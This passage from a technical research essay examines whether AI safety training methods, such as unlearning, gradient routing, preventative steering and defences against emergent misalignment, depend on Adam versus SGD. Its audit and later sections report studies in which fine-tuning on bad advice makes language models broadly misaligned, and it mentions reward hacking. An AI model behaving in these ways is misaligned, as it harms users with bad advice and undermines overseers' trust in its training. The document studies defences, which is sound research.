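$$\frac{c\,(g+\epsilon)}{c\,g+\epsilon}$$

With $g = 0.02$ and $c = 0.1$, as in the four runs, this gives:

| Epsilon | Treated step as a share of untreated |
|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 100% |
| $10^{-4}$ | 96% |
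| 0.002 | 55% |
| 0.02 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 11% |

If protection grows as epsilon increases, Adam's normalization was probably cancelling it. But a larger epsilon also shrinks the untreated steps. At an epsilon of 0.2, the learning rate has to be 11 times higher to restore this parameter's untreated step. Parameters with different gradient sizes would need different factors, so no single learning rate compensates exactly.

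### Momentum before and after normalization

The best control experiment to copy comes from outside safety research. In *Pre-Normalization Momentum Governs Optimizer-Induced Rank Bias*, Ravi and Sridhar studied deep matrix factorization, where a training program learns one matrix as the product of several others. The simplest solutions are low-rank, meaning they are built from few independent patterns. Adam reliably finds them, while RMSProp's solutions have far too high a rank, even though both optimizers divide their updates by $\sqrt{v}$.

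Small gradients are useful in this problem, as they are in the safety methods. Without normalization, the depth of the product suppresses weak patterns, so the strong ones are learned first. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ removes that suppression. Ravi and Sridhar asked why Adam succeeds anyway, and they suspected that momentum was the reason.

They tested momentum in two ways. First they removed $\beta_1$ from Adam, and it stopped finding low-rank solutions. Then they moved momentum to after the normalization, which did not bring the low-rank solutions back. Patitucci and Mokhtari (2026), in *Adaptive Optimization via Momentum on Variance-Normalized Gradients*, write the two orders as

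$$\text{before: } \frac{\text{avg}(g_t)}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon} \qquad\qquad \text{after: } \text{avg}\!\left(\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}\right)$$

where "avg" is the running average with decay rate $\beta_1$. Adam uses the first order, and an optimizer called LaProp uses the second.

Ravi and Sridhar's explanation is that averaging first removes noise. If a gradient is pure noise, independent from step to step, the running average has a variance of

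$$(1-\beta_1)^2\left(1 + \beta_1^2 + \beta_1^4 + \dots\right) = \frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}$$

times the original. At $\beta_1 = 0.9$ that is 0.053, and its square root, 0.23, is the factor by which the typical size of the noise falls. RMSProp's steps should therefore be about 4.4 times as large as Adam's in directions that contain only noise. When Ravi and Sridhar fine-tuned TinyLlama, a small language model, the ratio between RMSProp's and AdamW's update sizes closely matched the theoretical prediction. They also varied $\beta_1$ in the matrix problem and found stable low-rank solutions only from about 0.7 upwards, where the noise factor is 0.42.

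The noise formula can't be the whole explanation. If $v$ hardly changes, dividing before or after averaging gives the same step and the same noise reduction. For the order to matter as much as it did, $v$ must have changed appreciably over the steps that momentum averages. The experiments still show that momentum has to come before normalization in this problem. Comparing Adam only with plain SGD could not have shown this, because it would have changed momentum and normalization at once.

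A safety researcher could use the same swap to study how far masked parameters coast. With momentum after normalization, the old gradients have already been divided by the denominator, so the parameters coast for a total of $\beta_1/(1-\beta_1)$ full steps. With both decay rates at 0.95, that is 19 steps, compared with 38 under Adam. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, it is 9 steps, compared with 12. The difference between the two runs is the coasting due to Adam's denominator.

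Swapping the order would not make uniform attenuation work, because a constant factor cancels in either order. The factor also cancels if the optimizer divides by the gradient's estimated standard deviation instead of its root mean square, the other design choice that Patitucci and Mokhtari compare.

### Why SGD alone is a weak control

When a safety method works better under SGD than under Adam, the model may simply have learned less. Orvieto and Gower's SGD models predicted text much worse than their Adam models, even after 131 tuning runs for SGD and its clipped variants. A model that predicts ordinary text that badly probably also knows less about dangerous subjects, so it would look safer on a test of that knowledge. Clipping the gradient's overall length lowered SGD's perplexity by almost 16 points, so two researchers who both report "SGD" may have run very different controls.

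SGD also varied more between runs. Across three random seeds, two standard deviations of perplexity came to 5.14 for SGD and 0.21 for Adam. *Why Adam Can Beat SGD* (Jin, Liang and Zou, 2026) gives a possible theoretical reason. It compares how large the gradients can remain in the unluckiest fraction $\delta$ of runs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound for Adam grows as $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, while on some problems SGD does no better than $1/\delta$. For the unluckiest run in a hundred, these terms are 10 and 100. This is a worst-case result for noise of bounded variance, and language models may not resemble the worst case, but it is a good reason to use more seeds for SGD than for Adam.

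SGD is not always a poor optimizer for transformers. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They compared AdamW, RMSProp, SGD with momentum and plain SGD to separate the effect of momentum from that of the second moment. The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. Scores are averages over six benchmarks, with answers limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

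| Optimizer | Score, shorter answers | Score, longer answers | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 55.6 | 69.5 | 8.7% |
| RMSProp | 57.5 | 71.1 | 13.5% |
| SGD with momentum | 47.1 | 67.3 | 0.01% |
| Plain SGD | 55.8 | 70.0 | 0.01% |

Undertraining is therefore less of a worry in this kind of reinforcement learning, and SGD would be a more reasonable control for experiments on reward hacking. But AdamW changed hundreds of times as many parameters as SGD did, even though the resulting models scored alike. A safety method that depends on where the model stores a behaviour could therefore work for one of these models and fail for the other.

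Rounding may also affect the last column. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a parameter as changed if it moved by more than $10^{-5}$, and they suspect that rounding in 16-bit arithmetic erased many of SGD's smaller updates. A protected parameter might therefore stay still because of rounding rather than the safety method, so a control run should keep its weights in 32-bit precision.

SGD's learning rate in these runs was 0.1. AdamW's effective learning rate, $\eta/\sqrt{v}$, was between 1 and 10 for most parameters in a coding run, so SGD was probably taking smaller steps than AdamW for most parameters. In the learning-rate sweep, SGD trained about as well with a rate of 1, which would have matched AdamW more closely for comparing how many parameters each optimizer changed.

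### Matching the runs

Mrabah and colleagues' results show that a poorly matched comparison can easily produce an apparent optimizer effect. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on 1 to 16 labelled images per class, using a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ for both SGD and Adam. Across six datasets, average accuracy was 74.93% with SGD and 14.51% with Adam.

On three of the datasets, Adam's first update was 82 to 213 times as large as SGD's. Multiplying Adam's learning rate by a single constant, chosen so that its first step matched SGD's in size, raised its accuracy across the six datasets to 76.03%. This closed a gap of 60 points without any change to momentum or the denominator. The same correction on SigLIP, a related model, raised Adam's accuracy from 38.88% to 76.60%, compared with 76.28% for SGD.

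Mrabah and colleagues attribute Adam's loss of accuracy to a denominator that is too small because it is estimated from so few images. This seems to be a minor part of the problem, since at the start of training, Adam-like steps computed from the few images were only about three times as large as those computed from the full dataset. Most of the 82-fold to 213-fold difference would have remained with a perfect denominator, because a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ produces a different step size for each optimizer. Mrabah and colleagues also report that lower learning rates and warm-up restored Adam's accuracy.

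To avoid this kind of mistake, a researcher can match the runs as follows:

1. Tune the learning rate separately for each optimizer on untreated runs, with the same number of trials. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, extend the range. The median of Adam's $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ is a sensible first guess for SGD.
2. Keep that learning rate for the treated runs, and also try one value on either side. Choosing it for the best safety score would favour the method.
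3. Save checkpoints often, and compare runs at the same training loss on data that the method is not meant to affect.
4. Repeat the comparison between optimizers at the same total parameter movement.
5. Use at least three seeds for every arrangement, and give each treated run the same seed and data order as its untreated partner.

When a control run changes the learning rate $\eta$, the weight decay coefficient $\lambda$ has to change too, so that the shrinkage per step, $\eta\lambda$, stays constant. Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ for AdamW and $0.1$ for SGD. If a developer made that switch and left $\lambda$ at 0.01, $\eta\lambda$ would rise from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-3}$, and weights with no gradient would shrink by 24% over 270 steps.

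Total movement should mean the distance between the first and last weights, $\|\theta_T - \theta_0\|$, not the sum of the step lengths. The two can differ greatly when gradients are noisy. In a direction where the gradient is pure noise, RMSProp's steps are 4.4 times as long as Adam's, but over a long run both optimizers end up about equally far from the start, since momentum only spreads each gradient over more steps. Both numbers are worth logging, because a large gap between them means much of the movement cancelled out.

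The researcher should match how far the parameters move across the untreated runs of different optimizers, not between treated and untreated runs. Many safety methods work by making some parameters move less, so forcing treated and untreated runs to move equally far would remove the effect under study.

SGD and Adam runs will seldom match on both loss and movement at the same checkpoint. If the safety effect appears both when the runs are matched on loss and when they are matched on movement, the optimizer is an unlikely explanation. If it appears in only one comparison, the paper should report both results. Runs with equal loss can still have different internal representations, so even a well-matched SGD run can't replace the runs that change one part of Adam.

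Testing four arrangements, each in treated and untreated versions with three seeds, requires 24 runs, plus tuning. A sensible plan is to run all of them on a small model and repeat only the comparison between shared and raw denominators at full size. That comparison doesn't require a new optimizer family, but it still requires the learning-rate check described above.

### What a paper should report

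Readers need to know the optimizer settings to judge whether a result could be an optimizer artifact, and omitting even a small detail, such as where epsilon is added, can matter. Mrabah and colleagues' diagnostics use $\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$, whereas Adam normally uses $\sqrt{v}+\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, the first denominator cannot fall below $10^{-4}$, while the second can fall to $10^{-8}$. A gradient of $10^{-6}$ would get a nearly full-size step with Adam's usual denominator, but only about 1% of one with the diagnostics' version.

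Many safety experiments also have several phases, such as unlearning followed by relearning, and old values of $v$ can affect the next phase. *Second-Moment Memory in Coordinatewise Adam* (2026) shows that a single large gradient can slow later training because its square stays in $v$ for many steps. Suppose gradients are normally 1 and one gradient of 100 arrives just before relearning starts. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's equations give a denominator that cuts the next updates to about 30% of full size. Updates are still at 46% after 1,000 steps, so relearning would look slow for a reason unrelated to unlearning.

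The minimum list is short enough for one paragraph of an appendix:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Name, software version, learning rate and schedule for each group of parameters |
| Betas | Both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, even if they are the defaults |
| Epsilon | Its value, and whether the code adds it inside or outside the square root |
| Weight decay | Its value, whether it is decoupled, and whether the code multiplies it by the learning rate |
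| Clipping | The threshold, and whether clipping comes before or after the safety method changes the gradient |
| Place of the modification | During backpropagation, before the optimizer, in the first moment only, or after the step |
| Optimizer state | Whether the program kept or reset $m$ and $v$ between phases |

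## Checking published results for dependence on the optimizer

Most papers on safety methods don't include the controls described above, but their appendices and code usually show which optimizer the researchers used and where the training program changes the gradient. Readers can often use these details and Adam's equations to tell which claims might depend on the optimizer.

### Wrong results and wrong explanations

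A claim about a safety method usually combines a measured effect with an explanation of how the method caused it. The result is wrong if the effect does not exist or if something other than the method caused it. Even when the method did cause the effect, the explanation of how it did so can be wrong. For example, security vectors worked under Adafactor, although Zhou and colleagues' argument relied on the update rule of plain SGD, so the result is sound but the explanation is doubtful.

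The best defence of the published work is that most developers also train with Adam. A method tuned and tested under Adam works as reported under Adam, even if its designers are wrong about why. Dependence on the optimizer therefore casts more doubt on the explanation, and on whether the method transfers to other settings, than on the measured effect.

It still matters whether a result transfers to other training setups. A developer might switch to Muon, or might train for ten times as many steps, which gives Adam's second-moment estimate time to adjust to shrunken gradients. Rankings of methods are also more fragile than individual effects, because Adam may weaken one method without affecting another.

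### The audit

The table covers the main methods from the earlier sections and two studies of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) blocks internal features during fine-tuning. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares several defences in one set-up.

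"Depends" means changing the optimizer, or part of it, noticeably changed the result. Calling the result an optimizer artifact would be a stronger claim and would require matched training loss, which no safety experiment in the table has. "Holds" means the effect appeared under more than one optimizer. "At risk" means the equations give a reason for concern, but nobody has tested it. Each verdict applies to a claim rather than a whole paper, so some methods appear twice.

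| Method and claim | Optimizer and settings | Change to the gradient | Optimizer varied? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial projection reduces forgetting (continual learning) | Adam, AdamW, Adafactor, SGD with momentum | Before the optimizer; uniform along protected directions | Yes, and the denominator alone | Depends |
| SFRon unlearning protects privacy | SGD or Adam | Forget and retain losses share $m$ and $v$ | Yes | Depends |
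| NPO and GradDiff make forgetting last | Adam, sign-based and zeroth-order methods | Forget and retain losses combined | Yes | Depends |
| Gradient routing separates features, full masks | Adam, $10^{-3}$, betas 0.9 and 0.999; SGD, 0.1, momentum 0.9 | During backpropagation; selective | Yes, but on different tasks | Holds |
| Gradient routing removes a topic, partial masks | Adam, $5 \times 10^{-4}$, betas 0.9 and 0.999, weight decay 0.1 | During backpropagation; selective | No | At risk |
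| SGTM leaks little from unlabelled text | AdamW, betas 0.9 and 0.95, weight decay 0.1 | Before the optimizer; selective | No | At risk |
| GRAM confines dual-use knowledge | AdamW, betas 0.9 and 0.95, weight decay 0.1 | Core skips half of the dual-use text; selective | No | At risk |
| GRASP removes an unwanted trait | AdamW | Before the optimizer; uniform along one pattern | No | At risk |
| Preventative steering blocks a trait | AdamW, $10^{-5}$ | Through an added vector; selective | Single SGD steps only | At risk |
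| Inoculation adapters block a trait | AdamW, $10^{-4}$ or $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | Through a frozen adapter; probably selective | No | At risk |
| Security vectors block harmful training | AdamW for the adapter, Adafactor for the model | Through a frozen adapter; close to uniform if all data are harmful | No | At risk |
| Feature blocking prevents emergent misalignment | Not reported; learning rate $7.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | Through an extra loss; selective | No | At risk |
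| Ranking of in-training defences | 8-bit AdamW, $10^{-4}$, weight decay 0.01, betas not reported; reinforcement learning not reported | Differs by defence | No | At risk |
| SGTM blocks labelled text | As for SGTM above | Zeroed before the optimizer; selective | No | Unlikely to be affected |
| GRAFT confines reward hacking | Adam with a raw denominator | Before the optimizer; selective | No | Unlikely to be affected |
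| Interleaving safe examples | 8-bit AdamW, as in the ranking above | None; the data change | No | Unlikely to be affected |
| Safe LoRA; steering after training | None needed for the edit | None; edits finished weights or activations | Not applicable | Unlikely to be affected |

Among the three "depends" verdicts, the evidence is clearest for partial projection, where Hu and colleagues varied the denominator separately. It is weakest for NPO and GradDiff, where heavier unlearning could explain part of the extra durability.

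GRASP's projection itself looks safe, because AdamW put back very little of the removed pattern in its designers' measurements. The risk is in how GRASP chooses that pattern. It takes the strongest one in the weight change from an ordinary AdamW run, but Muon makes the patterns within each update about equally strong, so a different one might be strongest at the end. A trait that pushes the weights the same way at every step would still accumulate over the run, so GRASP may well work with Muon, but nobody appears to have tried it.

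Preventative steering is probably the safest of the at-risk methods. Grant and colleagues found that it shifted activations, relative to undefended training, in the same direction under AdamW and in single SGD steps. SGTM's leakage under other optimizers is harder to predict because Shilov and colleagues always used AdamW, though they varied the model size, the label error rates and the subject to forget, replacing biology with military history.

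As Kaczér and colleagues describe it, Safe LoRA projects a trained adapter's weights onto a direction associated with alignment. No optimizer runs after the projection to rescale the edit. However, the optimizer used in training shaped the adapter, so it may have affected how much the projection removes.

### Blocking features during fine-tuning

The features in *BLOCK-EM* come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned patterns, only a few of which are active at once. For Llama 3.1 8B, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used one with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model on bad financial advice, which made it broadly misaligned, and then chose the features to block:

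1. They compared the original and misaligned models on 44 prompts and kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They pushed each feature in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and pushed it the opposite way in the misaligned model to see whether that repaired it.
3. They repeated this at several strengths for the best candidates, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the 20 most effective features.

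They then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,E\Big[\sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$ in the model being trained, and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. For features whose activation falls in misaligned models, $z_k$ and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ swap places in the formula. The penalty is zero unless fine-tuning pushes a feature's activation past its original level in the harmful direction.

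Without the penalty, 40% of answers to unrelated held-out prompts were misaligned. The penalty reduced this to 21% at $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and 2.8% at $\lambda = 100{,}000$, but at the higher value 12% of answers were incoherent. Across six kinds of narrow training data, $\lambda = 13{,}000$ cut misalignment by 93%, and the model remained almost as good at the narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice. Penalizing 20 random features had no effect on misalignment.

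Misalignment returned as training continued, climbing back to about 32% after two passes through the data at $\lambda = 3{,}000$, even though the blocked features had stayed near their original levels. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found other features at the same layer that could now produce it. Restoring the original model's activations at that layer for each generated token removed the misalignment completely, so the layers above could not have been producing it by themselves. They conclude that the model had learned to produce misalignment without relying on the blocked features.

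The verdict is "at risk" because the effect of $\lambda$ depends on the optimizer, which the appendix doesn't name, although it lists the LoRA rank, learning rate, schedule and batch size. LoRA training code usually defaults to AdamW, so this assessment assumes AdamW was used. With SGD, $\lambda$ would affect only the pull of the penalty, but with AdamW the penalty's gradients also enter $v$, so they shrink the task's steps in the same parameters.

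The run was short enough for this to matter. With 5,900 examples in batches of 64, one pass takes about 92 steps. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam's corrected $v$ is then close to a plain average over the whole run. If a parameter's task gradient is always 1 and a single penalty gradient of 50 arrives, the root mean square by the end is

$$\sqrt{\frac{91 + 50^2}{92}} \approx 5.3$$

and the task's steps are about a fifth of their usual size. A high $\lambda$ could therefore protect the model partly by slowing down the parameters that feed the blocked features. Slower learning would also fit the return of misalignment in longer runs.

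The control with random features cannot rule this out. Fine-tuning barely changes most random features, so their penalty stays near zero and adds almost nothing to $v$. Another control randomly swapped which features the penalty keeps from rising and which it keeps from falling, which weakened protection. But a feature with the wrong sign also triggers the penalty less often, so this control also reduces the effect on $v$.

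**The strongest reply.** If AdamW had slowed learning substantially, the model should have learned the task more slowly too, and the task loss rose only modestly as $\lambda$ increased. Large penalty gradients should also be uncommon. If the task pulls a feature upwards with a gradient of size $g$, the penalty balances it when

$$z_k - z_k^{\text{base}} = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

At that point, the penalty's gradient is only as large as the gradient it opposes, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Slower learning also doesn't explain why misalignment came back through new features while the old ones stayed suppressed.

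This reply makes slower learning an unlikely main cause. The fall from 40% to 2.8% was measured on finished models, so it would stand even if part of the explanation were wrong. The useful range of $\lambda$ could still change with the optimizer, and so could the claimed result that feature blocking gives a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting and other methods. A run that computes $v$ from the task gradient alone would test this directly.

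### A comparison of in-training defences

Kaczér and colleagues wanted to find defences suitable for a company that lets customers fine-tune its models. Such a defence should prevent broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning the customer's task. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on four datasets of insecure code or subtly bad legal, medical and security advice, and then asked it general questions. Each training run used 5,400 examples and one of these defences:

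- A KL penalty, which discourages the model from changing its predicted probabilities, with a weight of 0.1.
- LDIFS, which penalizes changes in the model's internal activations.
- Preventative steering with an "evil" vector.
- Inoculation prompting, with a system prompt that told the model it was an evil assistant.
- Interleaving, which mixes in 5% of ordinary safe examples.

They also developed a better way to choose the safe examples. For each candidate, they compared its average loss under deliberately misaligned models, $L_{\text{mis}}$, with its loss under the aligned model, $L_{\text{al}}$:

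$$\text{score} = \frac{L_{\text{mis}} - L_{\text{al}}}{L_{\text{al}} + \varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps examples with a very low aligned loss from dominating. A misaligned model predicts high-scoring examples much less accurately than an aligned model does. Many of these examples were refusals, which made models less coherent, so the final version removes the refusals.

The table gives percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets. "Narrow" means misaligned answers within the training subject. The researchers wanted to preserve these as a sign that the model could still learn its task.

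| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Random safe examples | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected safe examples, no refusals | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

Kaczér and colleagues prefer selected safe examples because these worked nearly as well as preventative steering against broad misalignment and left narrow learning intact. Each score comes from one run, but the gaps between the best and worst defences are too large to be due to chance.

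Interleaving should also transfer well to other optimizers. It doesn't change any gradients, and the earlier problem with rare examples hardly arises. With 5% extra data and batches of 16, a safe example arrives about every 1.3 steps, and $v$ decays very little in that time.

The poor result for inoculation prompting may be due more to the settings than to the method. It cut broad misalignment by an average of 42% in the 7-billion-parameter model but by 80% in a 32-billion-parameter one. Kaczér and colleagues used a learning rate ten times that of Grant and colleagues, who got better protection in a model of the smaller size and found that it weakened with more training. Under AdamW, a higher learning rate also moves the weights further. Kaczér and colleagues also replaced the system prompt with the inoculation prompt, while Grant and colleagues put theirs in the user's first message because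 that worked better. No experiment separates these possible causes, so it is too early to attribute the weak result to the optimizer.

The KL penalty shows that an explanation can be doubtful for reasons unrelated to the optimizer. With the penalty, the model completely failed to learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, although it learned questions in Faroese well. Kaczér and colleagues suggest that the penalty blocks tasks that require very different behaviour from the original model's. But suppose that the code averages both losses per token. If the original model gives the correct token a probability of $p_0$ and the trained model gives it $p$, the total loss is lowest where

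$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} = \frac{1}{\lambda p}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $p_0 = 0.001$, the solution is $p \approx 0.97$, so the penalty should allow plenty of learning. This balance point is the same for Adam and SGD. One possible cause of the failure is that the code sums the KL penalty over tokens but averages the ordinary loss, which would make the penalty far stronger than its nominal weight. The failure did occur in this set-up, but a weight of 0.1 may have a different effect in other code.

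Preventative steering did badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school maths problems from 66% to 91%, and inoculation prompting and interleaving preserved the gain. With the evil vector attached, accuracy stayed at 66% at a strength of 1 and fell to 38% at 5. The settings given for these runs do not include the optimizer. A simpler explanation than an optimizer effect may be that in reinforcement learning the steered model writes the answers it learns from. If the vector spoils most of them, there is little good behaviour to reward under any optimizer.

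### Gradient routing: a robust verdict with narrow scope

Gradient routing is the only localization method in the table with full training runs under both Adam and SGD. Cloud and colleagues used Adam to train a network that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They let the digits 0 to 4 update only the top half of these numbers and the digits 5 to 9 only the bottom half. They then used a separate decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the bottom half. Over 20 runs, the decoder's average error was 0.32 on the digits 0 to 4 and 0.08 on the others, so the bottom half contained little information about the first group. The image classifier mentioned earlier, trained with SGD and momentum, showed a similar split.

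The equations agree with this, since neither optimizer can scale up a gradient of exactly zero.

The strongest reply is that these experiments differ in far more than the optimizer, and that the masks were not the only cause of the separation. The digit network was also trained with two penalties, one on the size of the compressed values and one on correlations between their two halves. In a version with separate decoders for the two groups of digits, removing both penalties cut the error on the digits 0 to 4 from 0.33 to 0.09, so the separation vanished.

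Adam may be important for those penalties. Some weights leading to the bottom half may respond only to the digits 0 to 4. The masks remove their reconstruction gradients, leaving only the penalty gradients. The penalty on size has a weight of just 0.003, but Adam would take full-size steps, while SGD would take small ones. In the classifier, brief tests suggested that routing caused the separation and the penalty on size only strengthened it, so the two networks may have separated their features in somewhat different ways.

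This is a serious objection to treating the experiments as a matched comparison, but it doesn't change the conclusion. Full masks produced separated features under both optimizers. We don't yet know whether SGD would separate them as well as Adam on the same task, or whether absorption of unlabelled data occurs without Adam.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to partial masks. To remove stories about trees, Cloud and colleagues multiplied the gradients for the original neurons by −0.75 on the word "tree". For words less specific to those stories, they used higher multipliers, such as about 0.27 for "bird" and 0.84 for "walked". They describe this as reducing the learning rate, possibly below zero. That is accurate for plain SGD, where multiplying a word's gradient has the same effect as changing the learning rate for that word.

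Under Adam, the description holds only roughly, and only for weights that also receive large gradients from other words. If a weight responds only to "tree", multipliers of −0.75 and −0.01 produce nearly the same steps, because Adam keeps the gradient's sign but not its scale. Cloud and colleagues tuned the multiplier under Adam, so their measurement of how well the topic was removed is still valid, but a developer who switched to SGD would have to tune the multiplier again.
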